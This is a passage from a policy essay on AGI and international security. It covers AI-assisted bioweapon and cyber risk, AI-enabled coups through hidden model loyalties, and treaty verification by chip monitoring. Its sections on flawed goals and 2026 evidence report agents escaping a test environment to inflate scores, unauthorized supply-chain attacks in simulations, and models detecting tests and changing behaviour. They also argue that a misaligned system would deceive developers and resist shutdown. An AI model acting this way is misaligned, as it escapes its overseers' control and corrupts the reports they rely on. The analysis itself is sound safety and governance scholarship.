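Fearon writes in Kreps and colleagues that the risk of terrorists using biological or chemical weapons was growing even before AGI became a serious prospect, and he expects AGI to accelerate it. He reasons that if people everywhere could design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion would try. He is slightly less worried about states, because they fear retaliation, can agree to arms control, and would have to protect their own people from any disease they released.

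*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a model's ability to help an attacker as a hazard, which causes mass harm only if somebody goes on to release a weapon. Before that, the attacker needs materials, equipment, practical skill and enough secrecy to avoid arrest. Suppose an attack has four steps and an amateur has a 10 percent chance of completing each one, so that the whole attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If an AI made one step certain, that chance would rise to 1 in 1,000. If it instead raised the chance of completing every step to 50 percent, the attack would have a 1 in 16 chance of success.

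Fearon suggests that producing and delivering biological agents may have been an important obstacle for terrorists. Large-scale production and delivery pose different problems from learning how to make an agent, and the authorities are more likely to notice them. An agent that spread by itself would weaken this protection. Fearon hopes that AGI would also be good at designing vaccines, and that governments would cooperate to restrict the dangerous uses. But this would be harder than restricting nuclear technology, because wide access to biology brings enormous benefits and forbidden work is difficult to detect.

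There is little evidence on how much AI helps people build biological weapons. In September 2025 Chin wrote that there had been no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. Fearon cites a review from the same year in which experts disagreed about whether designing an effective pandemic pathogen was feasible. Both assessments predate the strongest models of 2026. Researchers can test whether a model helps with separate, harmless tasks, but they can't safely test a whole attack, so they may never observe the step where an amateur would fail.

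### Cyberattacks in 2026

Cyberattacks are easier to study because a tester can build a network and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, does this with simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and an average of 22 steps across all attempts.

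Eight months later, two OpenAI models broke into a much harder network called Zero Energy. It had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, yet both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

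Almost any criminal group could afford that, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. Tests on real software and hardware show clearer limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite, the top level.

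Attacks outside the laboratory took longer to increase. In September 2026 software makers were already repairing flaws at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, experts had still not seen the number of flaws being exploited rise to match the number being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

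*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers take software that security teams built to test their own defences and run it with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. One tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. Some of the rise could reflect existing criminals switching to new tools, so the increase doesn't show how many more attacks succeeded.

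### What decides whether defence keeps up

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, and AI can push these in opposite directions. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 5 percent succeed, which gives 50 successful attacks. If AI makes attacks so easy that attempts rise to 10,000, but better security cuts the success rate to 0.4 percent, only 40 succeed. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary cybercrime, but much less so for a weapon that could kill millions, because a single success would be a catastrophe.

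Defenders find it harder than attackers to use AI freely. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that an attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds and can try again when it fails. A defensive program often has no such signal, and it works on systems that people are using, so a faulty repair may cause the shutdown it was supposed to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each risky step, which slows the defence down. The NCSC is building an automated system called Cyber Shield for government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon warns that organisations "cannot risk just waiting" for such systems.

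Defenders also need time to find and repair flaws, and they gain it if they can use a new model before attackers have anything as good. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since found a smaller gap, although that comparison doesn't show whether open models will soon match the sudden advance that began with Mythos Preview. A shorter gap helps attackers most where repairs are slow, as in hospitals or factories that can't easily stop their machines. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by asking every organisation to reconsider its risks, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

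### Subversion by small groups

Fearon's other worry is propaganda. He expects individuals, armed groups and governments to use AGI for influence campaigns that make people distrust one another and their institutions. Such distrust makes it harder for a society to act together, including against the dangers of AI. He thinks AGI is more likely to increase scepticism and division than to persuade huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wants, which he considers fanciful.

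That seems plausible, because a campaign to spread distrust doesn't have to convince anyone of a particular story. But its effect is hard to measure. Fearon says social media and other changes are already reducing trust without much help from AI, so a further fall wouldn't show that AI was responsible. Widespread scepticism could also make each new campaign less effective. Governments could agree to keep dangerous biological tools from terrorists, but Fearon expects less cooperation on propaganda because many governments use it themselves.

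### Taking power without soldiers or officials

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They think the leader of an AI company, a head of state or a military commander could use such AI to seize power.

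Someone trying to seize power might openly replace staff with AI systems that follow only their orders. A developer might instead build a hidden loyalty into a model, and armies and ministries could adopt it without knowing whose orders it would follow in a crisis. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover, hack its opponents and design weapons while nobody else had comparable systems.

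Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent. Twenty copies of the same AI model would probably all make the same choice, so if the model also had a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey would be about 90 percent. Real commanders influence one another, so the real difference would be smaller, but replacing many people with one model is still dangerous, even if the model is no more obedient than they were.

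The plotters would still need physical force. AI could take over office work well before robots and drones could occupy a capital, and until robots and drones can do that, a coup would depend on human soldiers. Competition between AI developers also makes it harder for one group to have the best systems to itself, although companies keep some of their strongest models private. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. If these measures worked, the ability to copy AI would help prevent coups, because every copy would refuse to take part.

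Fearon concludes that if AGI really gave its owner godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for citizens to trust even their own government with it. It would then make little sense for them to want their country to win the race to build it.

### The comparison with oil states

A government could also stop serving its citizens without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AGI economy to a state funded by oil. Most governments depend on taxes on people's work, which gives them a reason to pay for schools and hospitals and to listen when workers complain. A government funded by oil has less need of its people. If AGI did most of the work, the state might similarly be funded by taxes on AGI's owners instead of workers.

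The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Some oil-rich countries may have been badly governed before anyone found oil there.

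Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it saved much of the revenue in a public fund while continuing to tax its workers. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and AGI might replace people in all of these roles. Norway's success is therefore weaker evidence that good institutions would survive a windfall from AGI.

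Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates complicate the analogy in a different way, because they tax their citizens lightly but provide generous public services and many government jobs, which help to keep citizens loyal. The foreign workers who make up most of the population receive much less. So a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still spend money on those whose support matters. The danger is greater if AI also makes that support unnecessary, for example by letting a small police force detect and stop any rebellion.

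AI revenue also differs from oil revenue. A country can sell its oil abroad, but an AI company may depend on customers at home, who need an income to buy its products. Unlike an oil field, AI companies can also move some of their business to another country, which might make a government more attentive to them than to voters. The analogy identifies a real change in incentives, but it is a poor guide to how any particular government would respond, especially in a democracy where people can still vote the government out.

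### From flawed goals to resisting correction

Training AI to refuse unlawful orders depends on developers being able to give it the goals they intend. Rendall and colleagues explain why this is difficult and how failure could lead to loss of control.

Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward a model for behaviour that seems to reflect it. The model may find an unintended way to earn the reward. Even when it behaves well, the same reward could have led it to behave that way for different reasons. A programming assistant that aims to write sound code and one that aims to pass the tests will act alike until there is a way to pass the tests without writing sound code.

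Rendall and colleagues argue that a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek power, resources and continued operation, because these are useful for almost any goal. It would also have a reason to deceive its developers, who might otherwise correct it or turn it off. They think a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It could harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goal, without being conscious or hating anyone, much as a dam builder floods an anthill.

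The most disputed step in the argument is that a system with a flawed goal would seek power. A system may have reasons to acquire power without acting on them, for example if its goals are narrow or it also values obedience. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent system would recognise what is morally right, but Rendall and colleagues reply that it might not act on that knowledge. They quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of the AI researchers who responded thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

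### The evidence of 2026

Events in 2026 support the earlier steps of the argument better than the later ones. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment to improve a test score, a clear case of a model earning its reward in a forbidden way. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as using exposed passwords and keys.

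These systems broke rules while pursuing a task, which is different from having and protecting a lasting aim of their own. Simulations are also hard to interpret because leading models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A model may behave better when it detects a likely test, or treat an attack as harmless because it infers that the target isn't real.

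In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* accepted this as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

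Reassurance based on limited ability no longer holds once that ability improves. The Zero Energy tests involved another company's models and only one kind of skill, but the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successors shows how quickly ability can improve.

### What loss of control does to the value of winning

A country that wins the race to AGI gains nothing if it then loses control of the system. This risk lowers the value of coming first and is one source of the shared cost c in the RAND race model.

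Suppose, as in that model's earlier example, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Suppose also that loss of control is worth −100 to each country and has a probability of 2 percent if both hold back. With even odds of coming first, each country's expected payoff is then 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 100, or about 3.9. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first to 70 percent. If this also raises the risk of losing control to 5 percent, its expected payoff falls to 0.95 × 7.6 − 0.05 × 100, or about 2.2. Accelerating alone has no net benefit once the risk reaches about 3.5 percent. On these numbers, coming second to a rival that keeps control is also far better than coming first and losing control.

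A government might justify racing on the grounds that its rival is more careless, but winning the race makes everyone safer only if speeding up doesn't raise the government's own risk too much. Suppose the careful country has a 2 percent chance of losing control if it wins, and its rival has a 15 percent chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 8.5 percent. If the careful country accelerates, wins 70 percent of the time and lets its own risk rise only to 4 percent, the overall risk falls to 7.3 percent. If its own risk rises to 10 percent instead, the overall risk increases to 11.5 percent. METR's review suggests that even a developer that shows unpublished evidence to outside experts can't yet prove how low its risk is, so a government could easily believe its own risk was 4 percent when it was actually 10 percent.

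## How AGI could support peace, and the agreements proposed so far

AGI could also remove some of the reasons states fight. Fearon argues that wars can start because rivals misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises. Optimists hope that AGI would ease both problems and produce so much wealth that there would be less to fight over. But governments would have to share that wealth and check on one another, and the agreements they have reached so far provide for very little of either.

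### Would abundance leave less to fight over?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect new dangers, but also a chance to greatly improve living standards and how people make decisions together. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler explained why such growth should favour cooperation. If the world's resources are about to multiply, a country that settles for its present share still becomes vastly richer, and it would risk that gain by trying to take everything.

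Suppose two equally rich countries will each become G times richer if they stay at peace. One of them could try to seize the other's share, leaving it with twice as much as it would have had under peace. If it fails, it stays as rich as it is today. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to it, the attempt makes sense only when its chance of success is above ln G/(ln G + ln 2). This threshold is 37 percent for growth of 50 percent but rises to 87 percent for hundredfold growth, and few leaders could be that sure of winning.

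But some things stay scarce no matter how much an economy produces. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), because their value depends on having more than other people. Only one country can be the strongest, and only one government can rule Taiwan. Growth can also create new things to fight over. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves list races to grab resources in space among the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

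Growth also increases what the winners of a war can gain. In *Economic Shocks and Civil War* (2009), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model people who give up income now for a chance to capture income later. In a country that is permanently twice as rich, fighters give up twice as much but could also win twice as much, so growth alone doesn't make peace more likely. A temporary slump makes war more likely, because fighters give up less income during the slump while the amount they could win later stays the same.

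A government that expected an AGI boom would face similar incentives. If national income is 1 today and leaders expect it to be 10 within a few years, a war now would cost them part of the 1 but might win them part of the 10. The period just before the boom could therefore be especially dangerous. Drexler's argument avoids this problem only if a war would destroy the boom, which is plausible between nuclear powers but less so when a strong state attacks a weak one.

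Research on whether economic growth reduces conflict has produced mixed results. Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) found that economic development made neighbouring countries less likely to fight but distant ones more likely to, since rich states can send forces further. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) used changes in rainfall to estimate the effect of growth on civil war in 41 African countries. A five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by about half.

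The source of the income matters too. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, examined Colombia's civil war. It found that violence rose in coffee regions, where many people depended on farm wages, when coffee prices fell. Violence also rose in oil regions when higher oil prices left more revenue to steal, little of which reached workers. If AGI did most of the work, the income it produced would resemble oil income more than coffee income. Abundance therefore seems most likely to support peace if many people receive a share of it.

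### Better forecasts

Kreps expects AGI to help rivals see a crisis the same way. It wouldn't have to remove all disagreement to prevent a war. In the earlier example of misjudged strength, no settlement was possible when both sides thought they had a 70 percent chance of winning. If a shared forecast lowered both estimates to 60 percent, each side would expect to gain half the prize by fighting, after subtracting its losses, so an equal split would be enough to prevent war.

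The two sides would need to trust the same forecast, but each has secrets that would change it. A government that has found a way into its rival's air defences won't enter that fact into a shared model. If only one side had a much better forecasting system, its private estimate could make the disagreement worse.

Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, shares Fearon's doubt that AGI could reliably predict wars. Because attacks are rare, many warnings would be false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 suspicious military movements is preparation for an attack, and a system classifies 99 percent of movements correctly. It would raise about ten false alarms for every correct warning, so a leader who trusted each warning would usually be wrong.

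AI may be more useful for finding a compromise. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft statements for groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, a modest advantage. The result may not apply to peace negotiations, because the participants, unlike warring parties, had no armies and little reason to lie about what they wanted.

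### Monitoring treaties and keeping promises

An AI could search satellite images, trade records and sensor data for signs of cheating on treaties far faster than human inspectors. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump promised an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had an inspection system.

Drexler and others also hope that AI could inspect a secret site and reveal only what a treaty requires. Two governments would agree on a program, let it examine one side's files in a sealed facility, keep only its "yes" or "no" answer and erase everything else. This would be valuable because governments often reject inspections that might expose other secrets. But both sides would have to be sure that the program had no hidden instructions and that the host had shown it the real files. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary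 Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), some models can tell when someone is testing them, and AI deception is increasingly common in practice. A government would therefore have good reason to doubt a program that its rival had helped to build.

The most ambitious hope is that AI could make promises binding. In the earlier example of preventive war, the rising state offered half the prize later but had no way to make that offer believable. If its AI chips worked only under a licence that both countries had to renew, the rival could shut them down if the rising state broke its word. The rival would then have a reason to trust the offer.

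The same arrangement would give the rival a powerful means of blackmail, since it could refuse to renew the licence for any reason. Giving the decision to an AI would prevent this only if nobody could tamper with it and it interpreted the agreement as both sides intended. An agreement that turned out to be unjust would also be hard to correct. Binding promises are most useful when the terms are simple and a machine can enforce them through something it already controls, such as chips. They would be much harder to apply to borders or troop movements.

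### Why AI falls into a "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where two problems together make inspection difficult. Military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close look reveals far more than the agreement covers.

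Most weapons avoid at least one of these problems. Inspectors can easily distinguish a warship from a cargo ship. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons have much in common, but nuclear plants are separate enough that inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors checking a leading AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

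Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make more weapons hard to distinguish from civilian technology. A crewless warship doesn't need cabins or life-support systems, so it could look like an automated cargo ship. Software for a farm drone could also direct an attack drone after some retraining. But they think governments can influence how easy it is to tell military and civilian technology apart. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union used similar launch sites for space rockets and long-range missiles. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, which incidentally made them easy to distinguish from space rockets.

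### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that governments make military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would set the standards. Military systems might have to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and produce explanations of their decisions that people could check. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the rules to receive military AI or security guarantees. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports to countries that don't accept safeguards.

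Companies might join for commercial reasons:

- **Higher prices.** Timber with a certificate from the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and large retailers demand it. Governments could likewise buy only AI that meets the standard.
- **Fear of exclusion.** American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they could have lost $600 million a year if the United States had stayed outside it.
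- **Help from governments.** Under the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds from financing wars, customs officers do checks that the companies couldn't do themselves.

The weakness is that a government planning to cheat would leave the mark off. Vaynman and Volpe answer that audits and early commitments make cheating riskier, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. These measures help when inspectors know where to look, but not if the military model is a copy of a commercial one in an undeclared data centre.

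The cartel would also do little to slow the race to AGI, because it regulates how armed forces use AI, not how capable the models become. Vaynman and Volpe say that it can work only if the first state to reach AGI doesn't gain a massive first-strike advantage, secret leads are short, and cheating brings limited benefits. These are also the conditions in which states are least tempted to start a preventive war. The cartel could make ordinary rivalry in AI weapons more predictable, but it isn't designed to handle a rival that is about to gain a decisive lead.

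### What inspectors could check

Vaynman and Volpe think one dominant country couldn't control AI because the technology lacks choke points. This is truer of software than of hardware. The United Nations report identifies several steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80 percent of the world market: ASML for the most advanced chipmaking machines, TSMC for producing the chips and Nvidia for designing them. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements, including agreements to pace AI development, therefore begin with chips.

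The simplest check is of a chip's location. A server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within 1,500 km, since the signal travels both ways. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, could not reply to a server there in less than 25 milliseconds. This check could reveal smuggling, but someone who extracted the key could have another machine reply in the chip's place. The check also can't show who is using the chip over the internet or what the chip is computing.

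Compute accounting estimates how much work a country's chips have done. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, they complete about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could compare such totals with the training runs a developer declares. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips also save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check whether the snapshots fit the developer's records.

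With 10,000 hidden chips, a cheater would need 1,000 days for the same run. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, the run would take about 111 days after two years, so any limit on compute would need regular tightening. The amount of compute used in training also doesn't reveal what a model is for or how dangerous it is. Limits on training would have little effect on models that already exist. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from running thousands of agents, and nobody can take back a model once its owner has let people download it.

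Hardware guarantees would go further by building the check into the chip. *Part III* of a series commissioned by ARIA, a British research agency, describes an extra processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). The processor could prove that the chip had followed an agreed rule, or block work that broke one. In principle, it could do this without revealing the model or its data, which makes it the most direct answer to the dead zone.

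Rivals would have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, and suggest that blocs that distrust each other could each supply one of two processors. The device would lock if the processors' outputs didn't match. It would also need a case that both sides trusted, perhaps with one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie guess that this duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

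They also want representatives of each bloc in the factories, a register of chips and data centres, and destructive tests on perhaps one device in 1,000. If somebody tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. With 100, the chance would be about 10 percent, and with 5,000 it would be over 99 percent. So inspectors are likely to catch cheating on the scale needed to train a major model. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a finished model might require only one compromised device, which random testing would almost certainly miss.

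The largest gap is chips without such a device, including those already in use. Governments would have to register or retire these, and find any secret stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for cheating, as they do with nuclear weapons. They think a basic version could expand fairly quickly but high assurance would take longer, so governments would need to start well before AGI made an agreement urgent.

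### The United Nations track

The UN was late to address AI, and at first it avoided AGI. According to Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions in 2024, one initiated by the United States on safe AI for sustainable development and one from China on helping countries build AI capacity. That September, a UN advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which discussed an international AI agency but didn't recommend creating one yet.

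The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly thought this left AGI out. It asked for the expert panel that reported in May 2025, whose members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. The blog dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, reproduces much of the report. The panel wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures:

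1. An observatory would track progress towards AGI and warn governments of dangers.
2. A certification system would identify safe practices and check that an AGI was under control and didn't deceive its operators.
3. A framework convention, which is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves details for later, would sort AGI into levels of risk. Responses might range from technical standards to licences and joint laboratories for the riskiest work, with "red lines" that developers must not cross.
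4. A study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

The observatory seems the easiest to create, because it could begin with public information. Certification would be much harder, since developers can't yet prove that their own models are safe. The convention would bind only the countries that ratified it.

*A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) describes an open letter supporting a UN special session, which came through the Club of Rome, the think tank behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. In *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, on the Club's website, Glenn argues that fear of an uncontrolled AGI race should lead to agreements, as fear of an uncontrolled nuclear race once did. That precedent offers only limited comfort, because countries signed the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, 23 years after the first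 atomic bomb. Under the UN Charter, a special session needs a request from the Security Council or a majority of members, and in May 2026 Glenn was still looking for governments to ask for one.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and campaigners (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

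The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about six weeks of writing. At the United Nations launch, its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, repeatedly declined to recommend policies. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, and Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

The report mentions AGI only once, in a list of terms that people have used for AI. Glenn quotes Bengio's explanation that the panel has no working group on AGI because most members worry more about present harms, inequality and human rights. Bengio also expected the report to mention AI deception but not the loss of control that might follow. The published report does discuss loss of control at some length, and warns that the risk grows as AI systems act more independently, so it covers some of the main dangers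 of AGI even though it barely uses the term. But the panel, the UN's chief source of evidence on AI, can't study military questions such as whether AGI would upset nuclear deterrence, because the Assembly restricted both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for child safety, human rights, access for developing countries and renewable power for data centres. He also argued that countries should agree on how to test AI and who is responsible for it. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

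At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the proposal included reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Summit participants also asked for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, and for regional pools of chips that poorer countries could share.

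The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also warned in the speech that AI in nuclear command systems was "a recipe for catastrophe". Guterres spoke of frontier AI, not AGI, but rules for the most advanced systems would apply to AGI if somebody built it.

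| Body | What it can decide | How far it deals with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Former presidents' expert panel | Nothing. It advises the Assembly. | AGI was its whole subject. |
| Scientific Panel | What its reports conclude, on non-military matters only. | It names AGI once but covers loss of control. |
| Global Dialogue | No binding rules. It is a place for discussion. | AGI was not among the priorities Guterres set out there. |
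| Secretary-General | What to propose. Governments don't have to agree. | The November plan covers frontier AI. |
| General Assembly | Whether to create UN bodies or open treaty talks. Its resolutions on AI don't bind states. | It has held no special session on AGI. |
| Security Council | Binding measures, unless the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France vetoes them. | It has debated AI but adopted no rules on AGI. |

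The bodies that explicitly address AGI have no power over states. The World Economic Forum has none either, though its council on AGI published papers on risks and international coordination in April 2026, according to the Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils*.

### Washington, Beijing and the Paris Call

The United States under Trump rejects global regulation of AI. In September 2025 its representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the country opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States voted against the appointment of the Scientific Panel in February 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump and several technology executives reached an agreement in September that relies mainly on self-regulation. On 19 November Trump told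 foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

China is more favourable to the UN. In July 2025 it published a plan for global AI governance that gave the UN a central role, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China stresses capacity-building for developing countries and opposes technological barriers. These positions suit China, which faces American export controls and wants other governments to use its technology. They don't show that China would let foreigners inspect its most advanced projects.

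The United States and China agreed on one important point in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required no inspections, which probably made it easier to reach but also means that neither country can check whether the other is honouring it.

Governments that want to move faster have begun without the United States and China, the two strongest AI powers. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta also did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.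 They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Shared alerts could still help companies and governments avoid repeating an accident, and would reveal much less than an inspection.

### Would an agency like the IAEA work?

Sam Altman has suggested that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Vaynman and Volpe consider this comparison fundamentally flawed. Inspectors can weigh uranium and put cameras in a nuclear plant without learning much else, but a model is a file that its owner can copy in secret. The former presidents' panel also regarded AGI as far more complex to govern than nuclear energy, so it asked for a feasibility study rather than an agency straight away.

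The objection is strongest against an agency that would inspect models. An agency that counted chips and inspected factories and large data centres would have physical things to monitor, and hardware guarantees might eventually let it check training without seeing the models. It would still depend on governments to punish cheats. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but it couldn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the United States and China could each veto any action against it.

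An agency could also entrench the countries and companies that already lead. The treaty behind most IAEA inspections recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. A licensing system for AGI might similarly let existing laboratories continue while making it too expensive for newcomers to start. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some AI rules could protect industry leaders in this way, and the cartel they propose would openly set stricter conditions for outsiders.

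Countries outside the cartel would have little reason to accept this. According to the United Nations report, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. The report also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major AI governance discussions. Nuclear-armed states offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building nuclear weapons. The shared chips requested at the Barbados summit could be part of a similar bargain, but the countries that own most of the chips haven't agreed to it.

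Robert Trager and colleagues suggested another model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which an international body would certify a country's AI regulations instead of inspecting its companies. Members would refuse to trade in AI products or chips with countries that failed certification. Aviation works somewhat similarly, in that the UN's aviation agency audits how governments oversee safety and leaves them to supervise the airlines. Such a body would need to see fewer secrets than an IAEA for AI, and small countries could pass without having a leading laboratory. But it would cover only civilian AI, and if the United States or China stayed outside, members would have to decide whether they could do without that country's chips and models.

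## How much AGI could speed up economic growth

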